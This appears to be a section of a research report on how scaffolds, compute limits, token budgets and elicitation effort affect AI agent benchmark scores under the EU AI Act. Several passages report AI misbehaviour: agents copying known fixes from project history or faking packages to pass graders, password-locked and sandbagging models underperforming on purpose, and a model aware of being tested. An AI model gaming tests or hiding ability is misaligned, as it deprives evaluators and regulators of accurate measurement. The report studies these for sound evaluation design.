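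Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue that when comparable leading models attempt long tasks, the scaffold often causes at least as much variation as the model. They accept that a controlled grid of models and scaffolds could refute this by showing more variation between models. In the study by Dan and colleagues, the model explains about nine times as much variance as the scaffold, but most of that comes from Inkling, which is clearly weaker than the others. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 differ by only 0.9 points on average, no more than the gap between scaffolds for either model. So the claim may well hold for closely matched models, though not for models in general.

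### Separating the scaffold from luck

The τ-bench comparison shows how easily luck can be mistaken for a scaffold effect. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues tested three models on the same 15 retail tasks with each of the benchmark's four scaffolds, allowing one attempt per task. The table shows how many tasks each model solved with each scaffold.

| Scaffold | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
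|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-calling | 11 | 10 | 10 |
| Few-shot | 11 | 8 | 9 |
| Act | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| ReAct | 8 | 7 | 6 |

Changing the scaffold changed GPT-4o's score by as many as 4 tasks, or 27 points. It tied with Sonnet 4.6 for first place under Act and came last under ReAct. The researchers then reran Sonnet 4.6 with tool-calling without changing anything, and it solved 13 tasks instead of 11. A difference of 2 tasks between scaffolds is therefore no larger than the difference between two runs of the same setup.

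The evidence against ReAct is somewhat stronger, since it was the worst scaffold for all three models. Across the three, it failed 15 times where tool-calling succeeded, and the reverse happened 5 times. If these were 20 independent results, a split that uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time. But they aren't independent, because the models attempted the same 15 tasks. Also, nobody singled out ReAct before seeing the scores. No model showed a significant difference on its own. More tasks and more attempts at each would help settle the matter.

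A scaffold can also give the model answers to test tasks. The few-shot scaffold shows the model examples of completed conversations, and Kapoor and colleagues left it out of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's analysis because its examples overlapped with test tasks. They found the overlap in the airline tasks, while this comparison used retail tasks, so it may not have affected these scores.

### When the ranking changes

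A scaffold that raises every model's score may leave their ranking unchanged. The ranking changes when the scaffold helps some models more than others and their scores were already close. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measured this with 29,923 attempts from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Their inter-scaffold reliability estimates how well two randomly chosen scaffolds would agree on the ranking of the same models on the same tasks. A value near 1 means almost perfect agreement, and a value near 0 means that one scaffold's ranking is almost useless for predicting the other's.

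They calculate it as

ρ = (M + K/n) / (M + K/n + F + E/n)

where n is the number of tasks. M is the variance from lasting differences between models, and K is the variance from models being good at different tasks. F, for fit, is the variance from models suiting different scaffolds, and E is what remains. With many tasks, the terms divided by n become small and the result approaches M/(M + F).

The estimates range from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of research papers. If we ignore the terms divided by n, F is more than five times as large as M on the first benchmark and about a sixth of M on the second. Each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, so both estimates are imprecise, with 95% intervals of 0.004 to 0.577 and 0.631 to 0.947. The intervals don't overlap, so the benchmarks probably do differ.

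A low value can occur without unusually large scaffold effects. If the tested models are about equally good, M is small, and even modest differences in fit can reorder them. Hardy and colleagues therefore recommend recalculating reliability when the set of models changes.

Adding tasks hardly helps when fit is the main problem. With infinitely many tasks, the reliability of a model ranking would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153 on Online-Mind2Web, and by no more than about 0.10 on any benchmark. Adding scaffolds would help, because averaging over k of them divides F by k. If F and M were equal, for example, the highest possible reliability would be 0.50 with one scaffold and 0.80 with four.

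Combinations of model and scaffold are much easier to rank, with a reliability of 0.935 to 0.994. A leaderboard can therefore show fairly reliably which complete agent is better without making clear which one contains the better model. This is awkward for a law such as the AI Act, which classifies models.

A change of scaffold can also move models across a fixed cut-off without changing their ranking. Suppose two models score 50% and 60% with one scaffold, and another scaffold multiplies both models' odds of success by 1.65. The scores rise to 62% and 71%, and the order stays the same. With a cut-off of 61%, neither model would be in the regulated class if tested with the first scaffold, but both would be if tested with the second. Hardy and colleagues found that scores were substantially less reliable than rankings on every benchmark.

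A relative cut-off like the one Hobbhahn and colleagues propose avoids part of this problem, since a scaffold that helps every model also raises the reference model's score. However, this works only if the scaffold helps all the models about equally. The estimates suggest that this condition can roughly hold, as on CORE-Bench Hard, or fail badly, as on Online-Mind2Web.

### Why a model can suit one scaffold and not another

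The clearest mismatch is in Bjarnason and colleagues' experiments on SWE-bench Verified. At the models' usual temperatures, switching from nano-agent to R2E-Gym lowered Devstral-2's score by almost 29 points but raised Qwen3-32B's by 7.5 and DeepSWE-preview's by 3. Devstral-2's lead over DeepSWE-preview fell from 32 points to half a point. Each score is based on ten runs, so chance can explain very little of these changes.

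Training is one likely reason for such differences. DeepSWE-preview's developers trained it with R2E-Gym, using that scaffold's tools and message formats. Companies that make both a model and a coding tool can do the same, which may be part of why Opus 4.5 did better with Claude Code than with SEAL.

Strict parsing can also favour particular models. Suppose an attempt takes 60 tool calls and the scaffold ends it at the first malformed one. A model that makes such an error in 1% of calls gets through all 60 in only 55% of attempts, while one with an error rate of 0.1% does so in 94%. With a scaffold that lets the model correct the call, each error adds only an extra step, and the two models could score almost the same.

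Zhang, Xu and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for scaffolds that make the model check its work. A model that often submits wrong answers with confidence can gain a lot from a required check. A more cautious model may already check its work, so it gains less and still spends time on the extra step.

They consider a comparison valid if every model uses the same specified scaffold, or if every model runs with several scaffolds and the tester reports how much the results vary. Using one scaffold takes fewer runs, but the ranking applies only to that scaffold. If a regulator announced the scaffold in advance, developers could train their models to use it, and an equally capable model without that training could end up on the other side of the cut-off.

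## Tools, permissions and computing resources

A scaffold passes the model's commands to a computer, which may not be able to carry them out. In the calendar repair, the project's test suite might need 3 gigabytes of memory on a machine that allows 2, or take longer than the time limit. The correct date might depend on a time-zone database that is outdated on the test machine. The agent needs internet access to install a missing package, but that access also lets it look up the maintainers' own repair.

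Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks, considers the effect of this environment moderate compared with the scaffold's. In its experience, the environment usually matters little unless it is broken or lets the agent cheat on many tasks. Both problems have turned out to be common, and the size of the effect depends heavily on the benchmark.

### Anthropic's six configurations

Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 command-line tasks, each with a recommended amount of memory and processing power. When Anthropic's engineers ran it on the company's servers, their scores didn't match the official leaderboard, and as many as 6% of tasks failed because of server faults. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) traces the mismatch to how the servers enforced the recommendations.

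The agent works in a container, an isolated environment with its own share of the machine's resources. The software that runs containers has one setting for the memory it reserves and another for the limit at which it shuts the container down. Anthropic had set both to the recommended amount. If that amount were 2 gigabytes, an agent whose program normally uses 1.8 gigabytes but briefly needs 2.1 would lose the container and fail the task. The official leaderboard's servers tolerated such spikes.

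The engineers then ran the benchmark under six configurations, from strict enforcement to no limit, with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks. The table shows the three for which Anthropic gives error rates.

| Resource limit | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| The recommended amount | 5.8% | – |
| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | about 2 points higher, not significant (p = 0.40) |
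| None | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

Tripling the resource limit prevented most of the crashes but barely changed the score, because most of the agents that crashed weren't on the way to a correct solution anyway. The higher limit fixes a fault in the test by keeping brief spikes in resource use from shutting down containers, and it doesn't make the tasks noticeably easier.

Removing the limit altogether cut infrastructure errors by another 1.6 points and raised the success rate by almost 4 points. Even if every attempt saved from a crash had succeeded, that would explain less than half of the gain. The rest came from agents using methods that need a lot of memory, such as installing large packages or running many processes at once.

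The memory limit alters what the test measures, as one task shows. The task is to fit a statistical model called a Bayesian network. Some agents start by installing the standard Python packages for data science. Under a tight limit, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any code. Other agents write the mathematics themselves and need very little memory. A tight limit therefore rewards methods that use little memory, while a generous one also rewards agents that make good use of large resources. Both are real abilities, but an agent could be stronger in one than the other.

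Tripling the limit may still have had an effect, since a real gain of 2 points is easy to miss on 89 tasks. Anthropic saw the same pattern in its other models, though the size of the effect varied. It hasn't rigorously tested other companies' models. The effect was much smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Five times the memory raised the score there by 1.54 points, over 227 problems with ten attempts each.

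Anthropic recommends that testers specify both the reserved amount of computing resources and the shutdown limit, and keep them close enough that scores at the two levels don't differ measurably. It advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps under 3 points until testers document and match their configurations.

### Time limits

In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) at AWS AI Labs tested the effect of removing Terminal-Bench 2.0's time and memory limits. They ran each model five times with their own scaffold. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved for six of the models.

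| Model | With limits | Without limits | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 75.1 | 80.7 | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.9 | 83.1 | 9.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.6 | 79.1 | 6.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.1 | 76.0 | 3.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 62.7 | 74.6 | 11.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.6 | 43.4 | 1.8 |

Each score has a 95% interval of roughly 4 points either way, so Opus 4.6's move from second place to first could be chance. The gains for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 are too large to be chance. Haiku 4.5 gained little, perhaps because it couldn't solve the remaining tasks no matter how much time it had.

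Most of the improvement came from a handful of tasks that repeatedly ran out of time. Gupta and colleagues name five. Each of the benchmark's 89 tasks is worth 1.1 points, so an agent that went from never solving these five to always solving them would gain 5.6 points.

Time limits also explain part of what looks like a scaffold effect. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of all failed attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a repaired version of the benchmark, had run out of time. GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, than with Terminus-2, the benchmark's own scaffold. When the models had up to 32 times as long, that gap closed, and the gap for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini shrank from 30 points to 5. Terminus-2 had mainly made the models slower, which lowers the score only when time is short.

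A time limit also makes the score depend on the speed of the model's servers, because the clock keeps running while the agent waits for a reply. Anthropic has noticed that pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because replies take longer at busy times, though it hasn't measured the effect. A developer can reserve servers for its own tests, but an outside tester usually can't, so an authority that repeated a developer's test might get a lower score for the same model.

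Testers also have to decide how to grade unfinished work. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, Dan and colleagues stopped each attempt after 50 minutes and graded whatever repair existed by then. Gemini 3.8 Flash reached the limit on 78 of 642 tasks, but 65 of those repairs passed. It scored 94.9%, and would have scored 84.7% if every attempt that reached the limit had counted as a failure.

### Installed software

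OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* notes that an agent's correct repair can fail the grading tests if the operating system or Python version is wrong. Software that the test downloads can also change after the benchmark's release. Buchanan and colleagues found defects in 28 of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks. In 12, something outside the benchmark had changed, such as a package version or a web page. In 8, the environment was at fault; for instance, the memory or disk limit was too low even for the reference solution.

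They also cite a separate repair of the benchmark by the AI company Z.ai, in which fixes to the environment alone moved Claude Opus 4.5's score by 5.5 points. A model can therefore gain several points because someone repaired the benchmark between two tests.

### Answers within the agent's reach

The maintainers' fixes for the bugs in SWE-bench and similar benchmarks are usually on the public internet, and they may also be in the container. A software project's files normally include a record of its past changes, kept by a program called Git. If the tester resets the files to their state before the fix but leaves later entries in the record, the agent can read the fix with an ordinary command.

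Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports test results from a vendor, Cursor, which sells a coding tool and its own model, Composer. Cursor ran models on SWE-bench Pro in its usual setup and in a stricter one, which deleted the project's history before the agent started and blocked the internet, except for approved sites from which agents could install packages. Claude Opus 4.8 Max scored 87.1% in the usual setup and 73.0% in the stricter one. Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, and Opus 4.6 lost less than one point.

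Cursor also had an AI agent review all 731 attempts by Opus 4.8 Max in the usual setup. The agent classified 63% of the successful attempts as having retrieved the known fix instead of working it out. Those attempts account for about 55 of the model's 87.1 points, yet restricting access lowered its score by only 14.1 points. Opus 4.8 Max could evidently solve most of those tasks without looking up the answer, although it may have reproduced some fixes from its training data.

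The 14 points aren't a pure measure of cheating either, because some of them may have been lost on tasks where the grader rejected a correct repair. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken, many because the hidden tests require details that the prompt doesn't mention. Copying the original fix passes such a test, while a correct repair written from scratch may fail it.

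Independent tests confirm that agents find answers this way, but the effect on scores varies widely between models. Gupta and colleagues removed the later history from SWE-bench Pro and kept everything else the same. Qwen3-Coder Next's score fell from 57.8% to 43.4%, Opus 4.6's from 57.5% to 50.6% and GPT-5.4's from 59.9% to 56.6%. Most other models' scores changed by about a point or less.

Opus 4.6 lost almost 7 points in one study and less than 1 in the other. The prompts may explain the difference. Gupta and colleagues' scaffold encourages Claude models to make many tool calls, such as 50 or more, which could lead them to explore the history more. Jain notes that attempts to retrieve answers increased when the prompt told a model to keep working without stopping. To test the effect of prompting, Gupta and colleagues told Qwen3.6 27B to inspect the history before editing any file. It scored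 66.8%, compared with 49.7% when the later history was removed.

CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre within NIST, found much less cheating than Cursor did, though it used different benchmarks and models. Agents succeeded by cheating in at least 0.3% of attempts on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and at least 0.1% on SWE-bench Verified. CAISI left internet access on during the SWE-bench tests so that agents could install packages the tasks required.

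Blocking access also has drawbacks. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) describes a test that banned web retrieval, even though some bug reports link to pages or images the agent might need. The test also banned two Git commands that show past changes. Where the researchers couldn't disable these commands, they marked any successful attempt that used one as a failure. This catches cheating, but it also penalises an agent that only checked when an old function had changed.

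Agents may also try to get around the restriction. When Dan and colleagues cut off all network access except the connection to the model, some agents that couldn't download a package made a fake one. The fakes passed when the grader ran in the agent's own container but failed when the researchers graded the repair on a clean copy of the project.

Whether to let an agent search for existing fixes depends on what the score should measure. Finding a fix this way is useful in ordinary work, and the AI Act's Annex XIII counts a model's tools as relevant. But an agent that finds published fixes gives poor evidence that the model could repair a bug nobody has fixed. There is also little evidence on how much legitimate searching helps because, as *BeyondSWE* (2026) notes, commercial coding agents combine search with their own prompts and tools, which makes the effect of search hard to isolate.

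### Tasks that crash or never run

Testers often leave out tasks that don't work on their computers. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the benchmark's 500 tasks and Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 489, though Anthropic used all 500 for later models. Epoch AI uses 484. Typical problems are conflicting package versions and tests that need internet access.

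Suppose an agent attempts 477 tasks and solves 334. Its score depends on how the tester treats the other 23.

| Treatment of the 23 tasks | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 334 / 477 | 70.0% |
| Counted as failures | 334 / 500 | 66.8% |
| Repaired and run, with 12 solved | 346 / 500 | 69.2% |
| Repaired and run, with all 23 solved | 357 / 500 | 71.4% |

The gap between the first two rows equals the first score multiplied by the share of missing tasks, or 70.0 × 23/500 = 3.2 points. If the cut-off were 68%, the choice between them would alone decide whether the law covered the model. Dropping the missing tasks gives the right score only if the agent would have solved them at the same rate as the rest, and tasks that are hard to run may also be unusually hard or easy to solve.

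If the tester omits the same tasks for every model, comparisons on the remaining tasks are still fair. Crashes during a test are harder to handle because the agent may have caused them. An agent that uses up the available memory on difficult tasks would get a higher score if the tester dropped those attempts. In Anthropic's strictest configuration, 5.8% of attempts ended in infrastructure errors. At that rate, dropping crashes instead of counting them as failures would raise a score of 60% to 63.7%, although most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway.

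There is no common rule for handling technical failures. Gupta and colleagues count every crash as a failure, and *TerminalWorld* (2026) drops tasks on which the scaffold failed before the agent could start. *TraceBench* (2026) restarts attempts ended by a server or container fault. Restarting is probably the fairest of the three if the fault was clearly unrelated to the agent.

Restarts can inflate a score if they also cover ordinary failures. In their comparison of scaffolds, Dan and colleagues repeated any attempt that had crashed or run out of time without passing. With one repeat, an agent that solves a task half the time and otherwise runs out of time would succeed 75% of the time. Dan and colleagues applied the rule to every combination of model and scaffold, but it still helped slow agents more than those that finished on time with a wrong answer.

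### What someone needs to repeat the test

NIST advises testers to share transcripts of the attempts, or information about the configuration and how they reviewed the results. Besides the prompt, scaffold, model settings and number of runs, a report would need to state:

- the benchmark's version, and which tasks the tester left out and why
- the reserved amount and shutdown limit for memory, and the limits on processors and disk space
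- the time limits for each task and each command, and whether the grader accepts unfinished work
- the hardware, the number of tasks running at once, the service that hosted the model and the dates of the test
- the operating system and the exact version of every installed package, preferably with a copy of the container
- which sites the agent could reach, including through search tools that run on the model provider's servers
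- whether the container held later project history or other files that reveal answers
- whether grading took place in the agent's container or a clean one
- how many attempts crashed, and whether the tester dropped them, repeated them or counted them as failures

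## Elicitation effort and the budget given to the model

A tester can document every setting and still report a score far below what the model can do. Suppose the agent repairing the calendar library reaches its limit of 2 million tokens halfway through the diagnosis. Another tester might let it continue to 20 million, or give it five fresh attempts and keep the repair that passes the most tests. These are forms of elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), treats elicitation as a safeguard against underestimating advanced models.

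*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) estimates how much more training compute would have produced the same improvement as each of these methods. Most matched more than a fivefold increase, and some more than a twentyfold increase, while fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The models are long outdated, and the estimates came from published results instead of new experiments. But the comparison shows a gap in legal triggers based on training compute. If a better prompt and better tools match a fivefold increase, a model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ operations performs like one trained with 1.5 × 10²⁵, yet still falls below the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵.

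### Reasoning settings and token budgets

The easiest way to improve a model's performance is to raise its reasoning setting, which controls how much reasoning it generates before it answers or acts. This takes more tokens and time but no skill. The gains can stop at some point. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) allowed 16,000 reasoning tokens per model call because accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, reportedly peaks there.

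The setting can also fail without the tester noticing. When Epoch AI used OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss on Amazon's servers through an intermediary, the setting never reached the model, which performed the same at all three levels.

A token budget limits the total number of tokens the model reads and writes during an attempt. An agent that takes 100 steps and rereads 50,000 tokens of context at each one uses 5 million tokens, even if it writes very little. Long tasks therefore need large budgets. Most of the good evidence on them comes from AISI.

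In March 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular tested models on private hacking tasks with far larger token budgets than usual. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models made better use of the extra tokens than older ones. At the 50-million limit, the average run cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60.

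AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds on 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. The token budget doubles 4.6 times over that range, so each doubling adds about 5.4 percentage points on average. At that rate, the model would be below a 20% cut-off with 10 million tokens and above it with 15 million.

Irregular suggests choosing a budget by cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This is high when the budget is too small for attempts to succeed, falls as successes appear, and rises again when extra tokens go mostly to attempts that would fail anyway. But the budget that minimizes cost per success can leave the model performing far below its full ability. In AISI's example, if every attempt used its whole budget, cost per success would be lowest at about 3 million tokens, where the model succeeds only 8% of the time.

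AISI's July follow-up, *More compute, more capability*, shows that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the strongest models' 80% time horizon on hacking tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. Progress also looked faster at the larger budget, where the trend for models released over the past year was about 60% steeper.

Tasks that take people longer also take agents more tokens. AISI roughly estimates thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long one. A fixed budget therefore runs out first on the longest tasks, which are the ones that determine a long time horizon. In one test, The Last Ones, an agent attacks a simulated company network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

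AISI found the same relationship in METR's data on 211 software tasks. But METR's results suggest that gains on some software tasks may not continue at very large budgets, so it would be wrong to apply the hacking curve to every task.

### Where the curves level off

McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, tested six models, ranging from Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on five other benchmarks with one scaffold. When an agent's context filled up, the scaffold replaced the older part with a summary. The agent could submit new answers until its budget ran out or it began to repeat itself. The table compares the usual budget with the largest one they tried, measured in total tokens.

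| Benchmark | Usual budget | Largest budget | Average gain in points | Still rising at the end? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | A few models |
| FrontierMath (12 problems) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | Mostly the newer models |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | All six models |
| SWE-bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | Some models |
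| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | None |

Tokens still matter on the two software benchmarks, despite the small gains there. Their usual budgets are already large, and AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on them by about 25%, so a tester who stopped at 1 million would miss most of that gain.

Whether a curve has levelled off is also hard to judge. For a score y and a largest budget B, McFadyen and colleagues calculate

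g = [y(B) − y(B/2)] / log₁₀ 2

and consider the curve level if g is below 1 point per tenfold increase. That means that the last doubling added less than 0.3 points. On Terminal-Bench, five attempts at each of 86 tasks make 430 attempts, so two late successes are enough to make the curve count as rising. On the 12 FrontierMath problems, one is enough.

Newer models usually gained more from large budgets, mainly because they solved harder tasks and solved them more consistently. This weakens the argument by Hobbhahn and colleagues that a regulator can use an ordinary scaffold because it needs only relative differences. If the tested model is newer than the reference model, a small budget can hide part of its lead. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at matched budgets over a wide range and reporting the whole curve.

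### Several attempts and choosing the best

Cost rises in proportion to the number of attempts, while gains in pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, level off. On a task that a model solves 20% of the time, pass@k is 67% with five attempts, 89% with ten and 99% with twenty. More attempts don't help if the model can never solve the task.

Giving a model two attempts at each problem can raise its score. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro on 48 very hard mathematics problems, one in the web app and one with Epoch AI's scaffold. The model solved six problems (13%) in each run, but not the same six, and it solved eight (17%) in at least one of the two runs.

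These figures assume that someone can recognise the successful attempt. A person who picks one of twenty attempts at random still succeeds only 20% of the time. Recognising success is easy when a program can check the result, as with a working exploit or a formal proof, but much harder with medical advice.

McFadyen and colleagues measured how much such checking raises scores by letting agents submit answers repeatedly. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmission added 25.2 points when the agent was told whether each answer was correct, but only 9.3 when it wasn't. Even the second figure is inflated, because an attempt counted as solved if any of its answers was right. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks, though not on SWE-bench Pro. In a small pilot, a language model that chose among the answers recovered much of the difference on some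 benchmarks.

Two testers who give the same model the same budget could also get different scores if one uses it on a single long attempt and the other on several short ones. Splitting the budget into ten attempts, and counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeded, raised the success rate on Humanity's Last Exam from 41.7% to 60.6%, but on SWE-bench Pro only from 67.3% to 70.1%. On FrontierMath, three of the newer models did worse with ten attempts of 1 million tokens each than with one of 10 million.

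### Expert tuning and fine-tuning

Tuning the prompts and tools takes skilled labour instead of tokens. The gains can be as large as the scaffold effects described earlier, but AISI's curves don't show how these gains grow with hours of work, so it's hard to say when a team should stop tuning.

Some elicitation work only requires knowing how a model is meant to run. Epoch AI notes that the AI company MiniMax reports a 23-point difference on τ-bench between its own interface and the standard one. An outside tester may depend on the developer for this knowledge. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided a guide to setting up the Codex scaffold, a "railfree" version of the model, and access to the model's raw reasoning.

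Fine-tuning trains the model further, usually on examples of the task done well. It can bring out an ability that prompting doesn't, but it requires access to the model's weights or to a training service, and someone has to produce the examples. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to restore the hidden ability without the password.

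When a model needs only a few fine-tuning examples to show an ability, the gains level off quickly, and the model almost certainly had the ability already. After thousands of examples, the model may have learned something new, and the score would describe the fine-tuned model more than the original. Fine-tuning is also less reliable for eliciting abilities beyond those of human experts, because nobody can write good demonstrations of them.

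### Two solved problems or five

*FrontierMath Erdős*, a mathematics test from September 2026 by Adamczewski and Bloom, illustrates several of these choices. It gave five models 68 conjectures posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. The agent had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. It got one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the others solved none.

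Adamczewski and Bloom also gave Astra further attempts with larger budgets and different configurations. Across all attempts it solved five.

| Conjecture | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The first two look certain only at this budget. Judging by the cost of each success, Astra would have solved an average of 0.3 conjectures with a limit of $100, 1.2 with $200 and 2.0 with $300. These estimates are rough because the configurations varied and an agent with a smaller budget might have worked differently.

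The official score also depended on an accounting correction. OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices, so the software used those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which were about half as high. As a result, attempts meant to stop at $300 continued to at least $545. Astra disproved conjecture 1 in that run for $405, and Adamczewski and Bloom excluded the result for exceeding the limit. With a limit of $405, the score would have been three out of 68 instead of two.

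The number of solutions grew more slowly than spending. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, about 11 times the roughly $20,000 spent on the official run, and produced two and a half times as many solutions. Of the 63 conjectures that Astra never solved, 56 had two to five completed attempts each. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 conjectures had been solved by 29 October, many of them in a single release of proofs by OpenAI. That total includes work by other people and systems, so it isn't an estimate of what Astra could do.

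### Why weak tests understate ability

Run variance can push a score up or down, but weak elicitation only pushes it down. If S(e) is a model's expected score with elicitation method e, its best attainable score S* is the highest S(e) over all methods. Every test uses some particular method, so

S(e) ≤ S*

A low score therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks an ability. A high score is good evidence that the model has the ability, if the agent didn't cheat and the tester gave it no help that a real user would lack. Telling an agent whether each guess is right can be that kind of help.

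Testers who try hard to find the best setup can also overestimate the agent's score. Suppose ten setups are equally good and each is run once, with a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points. The highest of the ten scores will be about 2.3 points too high on average. Running the winning setup again and reporting only the new score removes this error.

Because S* covers methods that nobody has tried yet, a model's measured ability can rise after its release without any change to the model. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk's claim that, after Astra proved that nonsofic groups (a kind of algebraic object) exist, two already available models proved it in their ordinary chat interfaces. If that is true, those models had the ability before anyone asked them the right question. But knowing that a proof exists is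 a useful hint, so the comparison isn't clean.

### Effort that few users could match

A fair objection to extreme effort is that it measures performance most people could never reach. Hardly anyone will spend $220,000 on 68 mathematics problems. If a law concerns what ordinary customers can do, a test with a moderate budget and a standard product is a better measure than a search by specialists.

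The objection that high-effort scores don't reflect what a typical user would get is much weaker for hacking. A single attacker can do serious harm, so the typical user isn't the relevant one. Large budgets also require little money or skill. AISI's long runs cost about as much as lunch. Folkerts, Payne and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* that increasing the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, without any special skill on the operator's part. AISI expects large budgets to become more accessible as the cost per token falls.

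McFadyen and colleagues see a use for both ends of the curve. The low end shows what people with few resources could do and the high end shows what a well-funded group could do, but a single score can't show both.

Evaluators also have a practical reason to limit effort. AISI kept a 2.5-million-token cap for some of its time-horizon estimates, although it knew that the cap and its simple scaffold understated the models' ability. Without the cap, the models succeeded too often for AISI to calculate a horizon.

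### Reasons to score low

A developer usually wants a high score because customers compare models, but it has a reason to want a low one if a score above the cut-off brings legal duties. It can lower the score by choosing a small token budget, a plain prompt and one attempt per task, and still report the setup and results accurately.

The developer could also train the model to fail while keeping the ability available for its own use. The password-locked models show that this is technically possible.

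A model may even underperform without its developer intending it. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, Meinke, Schoen and colleagues (2024) gave models an arithmetic test along with documents that said a high score would lead the developers to remove their arithmetic ability. Several models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave more wrong answers than they did without that threat. Because the researchers planted the documents, the experiment shows that models can do this, but not how often they do it in ordinary tests.

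A model can underperform on purpose only if it realises that it is being tested. METR observed substantial awareness of being tested in GPT-5.6 Sol, which reasoned about its evaluation environment, but METR didn't report that the model held back. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model misbehaved openly, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. It would be more worried if a later model misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection.

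### Safeguards in the European proposal

Hobbhahn and colleagues discuss weak elicitation and deliberate underperformance by developers. They would prohibit training on the test questions to raise or lower the score, and would rely on statistical analysis and whistleblowers to detect violations. The authority could also use hidden test sets, because a model trained to fail the public questions should do noticeably better on similar questions its developer has never seen. A model that recognises tests in general could fail both sets, and the proposal has no specific safeguard against that.

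They also rely on reputation, because a low score makes a model look bad to customers. This works only if customers see the same score as the authority. A developer could accurately advertise a result from its best scaffold to customers and submit one from the minimum scaffold to the authority.

The most concrete safeguard lets the authority repeat the test. If the authority gets substantially better performance "with the same methods the model provider has claimed they were using", its result takes precedence. This would catch a developer that lied about its methods or applied them badly, but not one that honestly reported a budget of 1 million tokens, because the authority would have to use the same budget. Hobbhahn and colleagues concede that weak elicitation may be easier on agent tests than on question sets, for which they specify the procedure in detail.

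Their cost guideline also limits effort. They suggest that a benchmark may be too expensive if it costs more than $1,000 to run. For the 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, that allows $20 per task, enough for two attempts at the average price of AISI's 50-million-token runs. FrontierMath Erdős would cost about 20 times the guideline amount.

### The elicitation standard in the EU Code of Practice

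The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) helps developers show that they comply with the AI Act. Appendix 3.2 of its safety and security chapter covers elicitation, and the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the requirements. Developers that sign the Code must use at least state-of-the-art methods that minimise both weak elicitation and deception by the model. Their elicitation must match what potential misusers could achieve and how customers are expected to use the model. Examples of elicitation methods include fine-tuning the model and adjusting its token budget, tools, scaffold and prompts.

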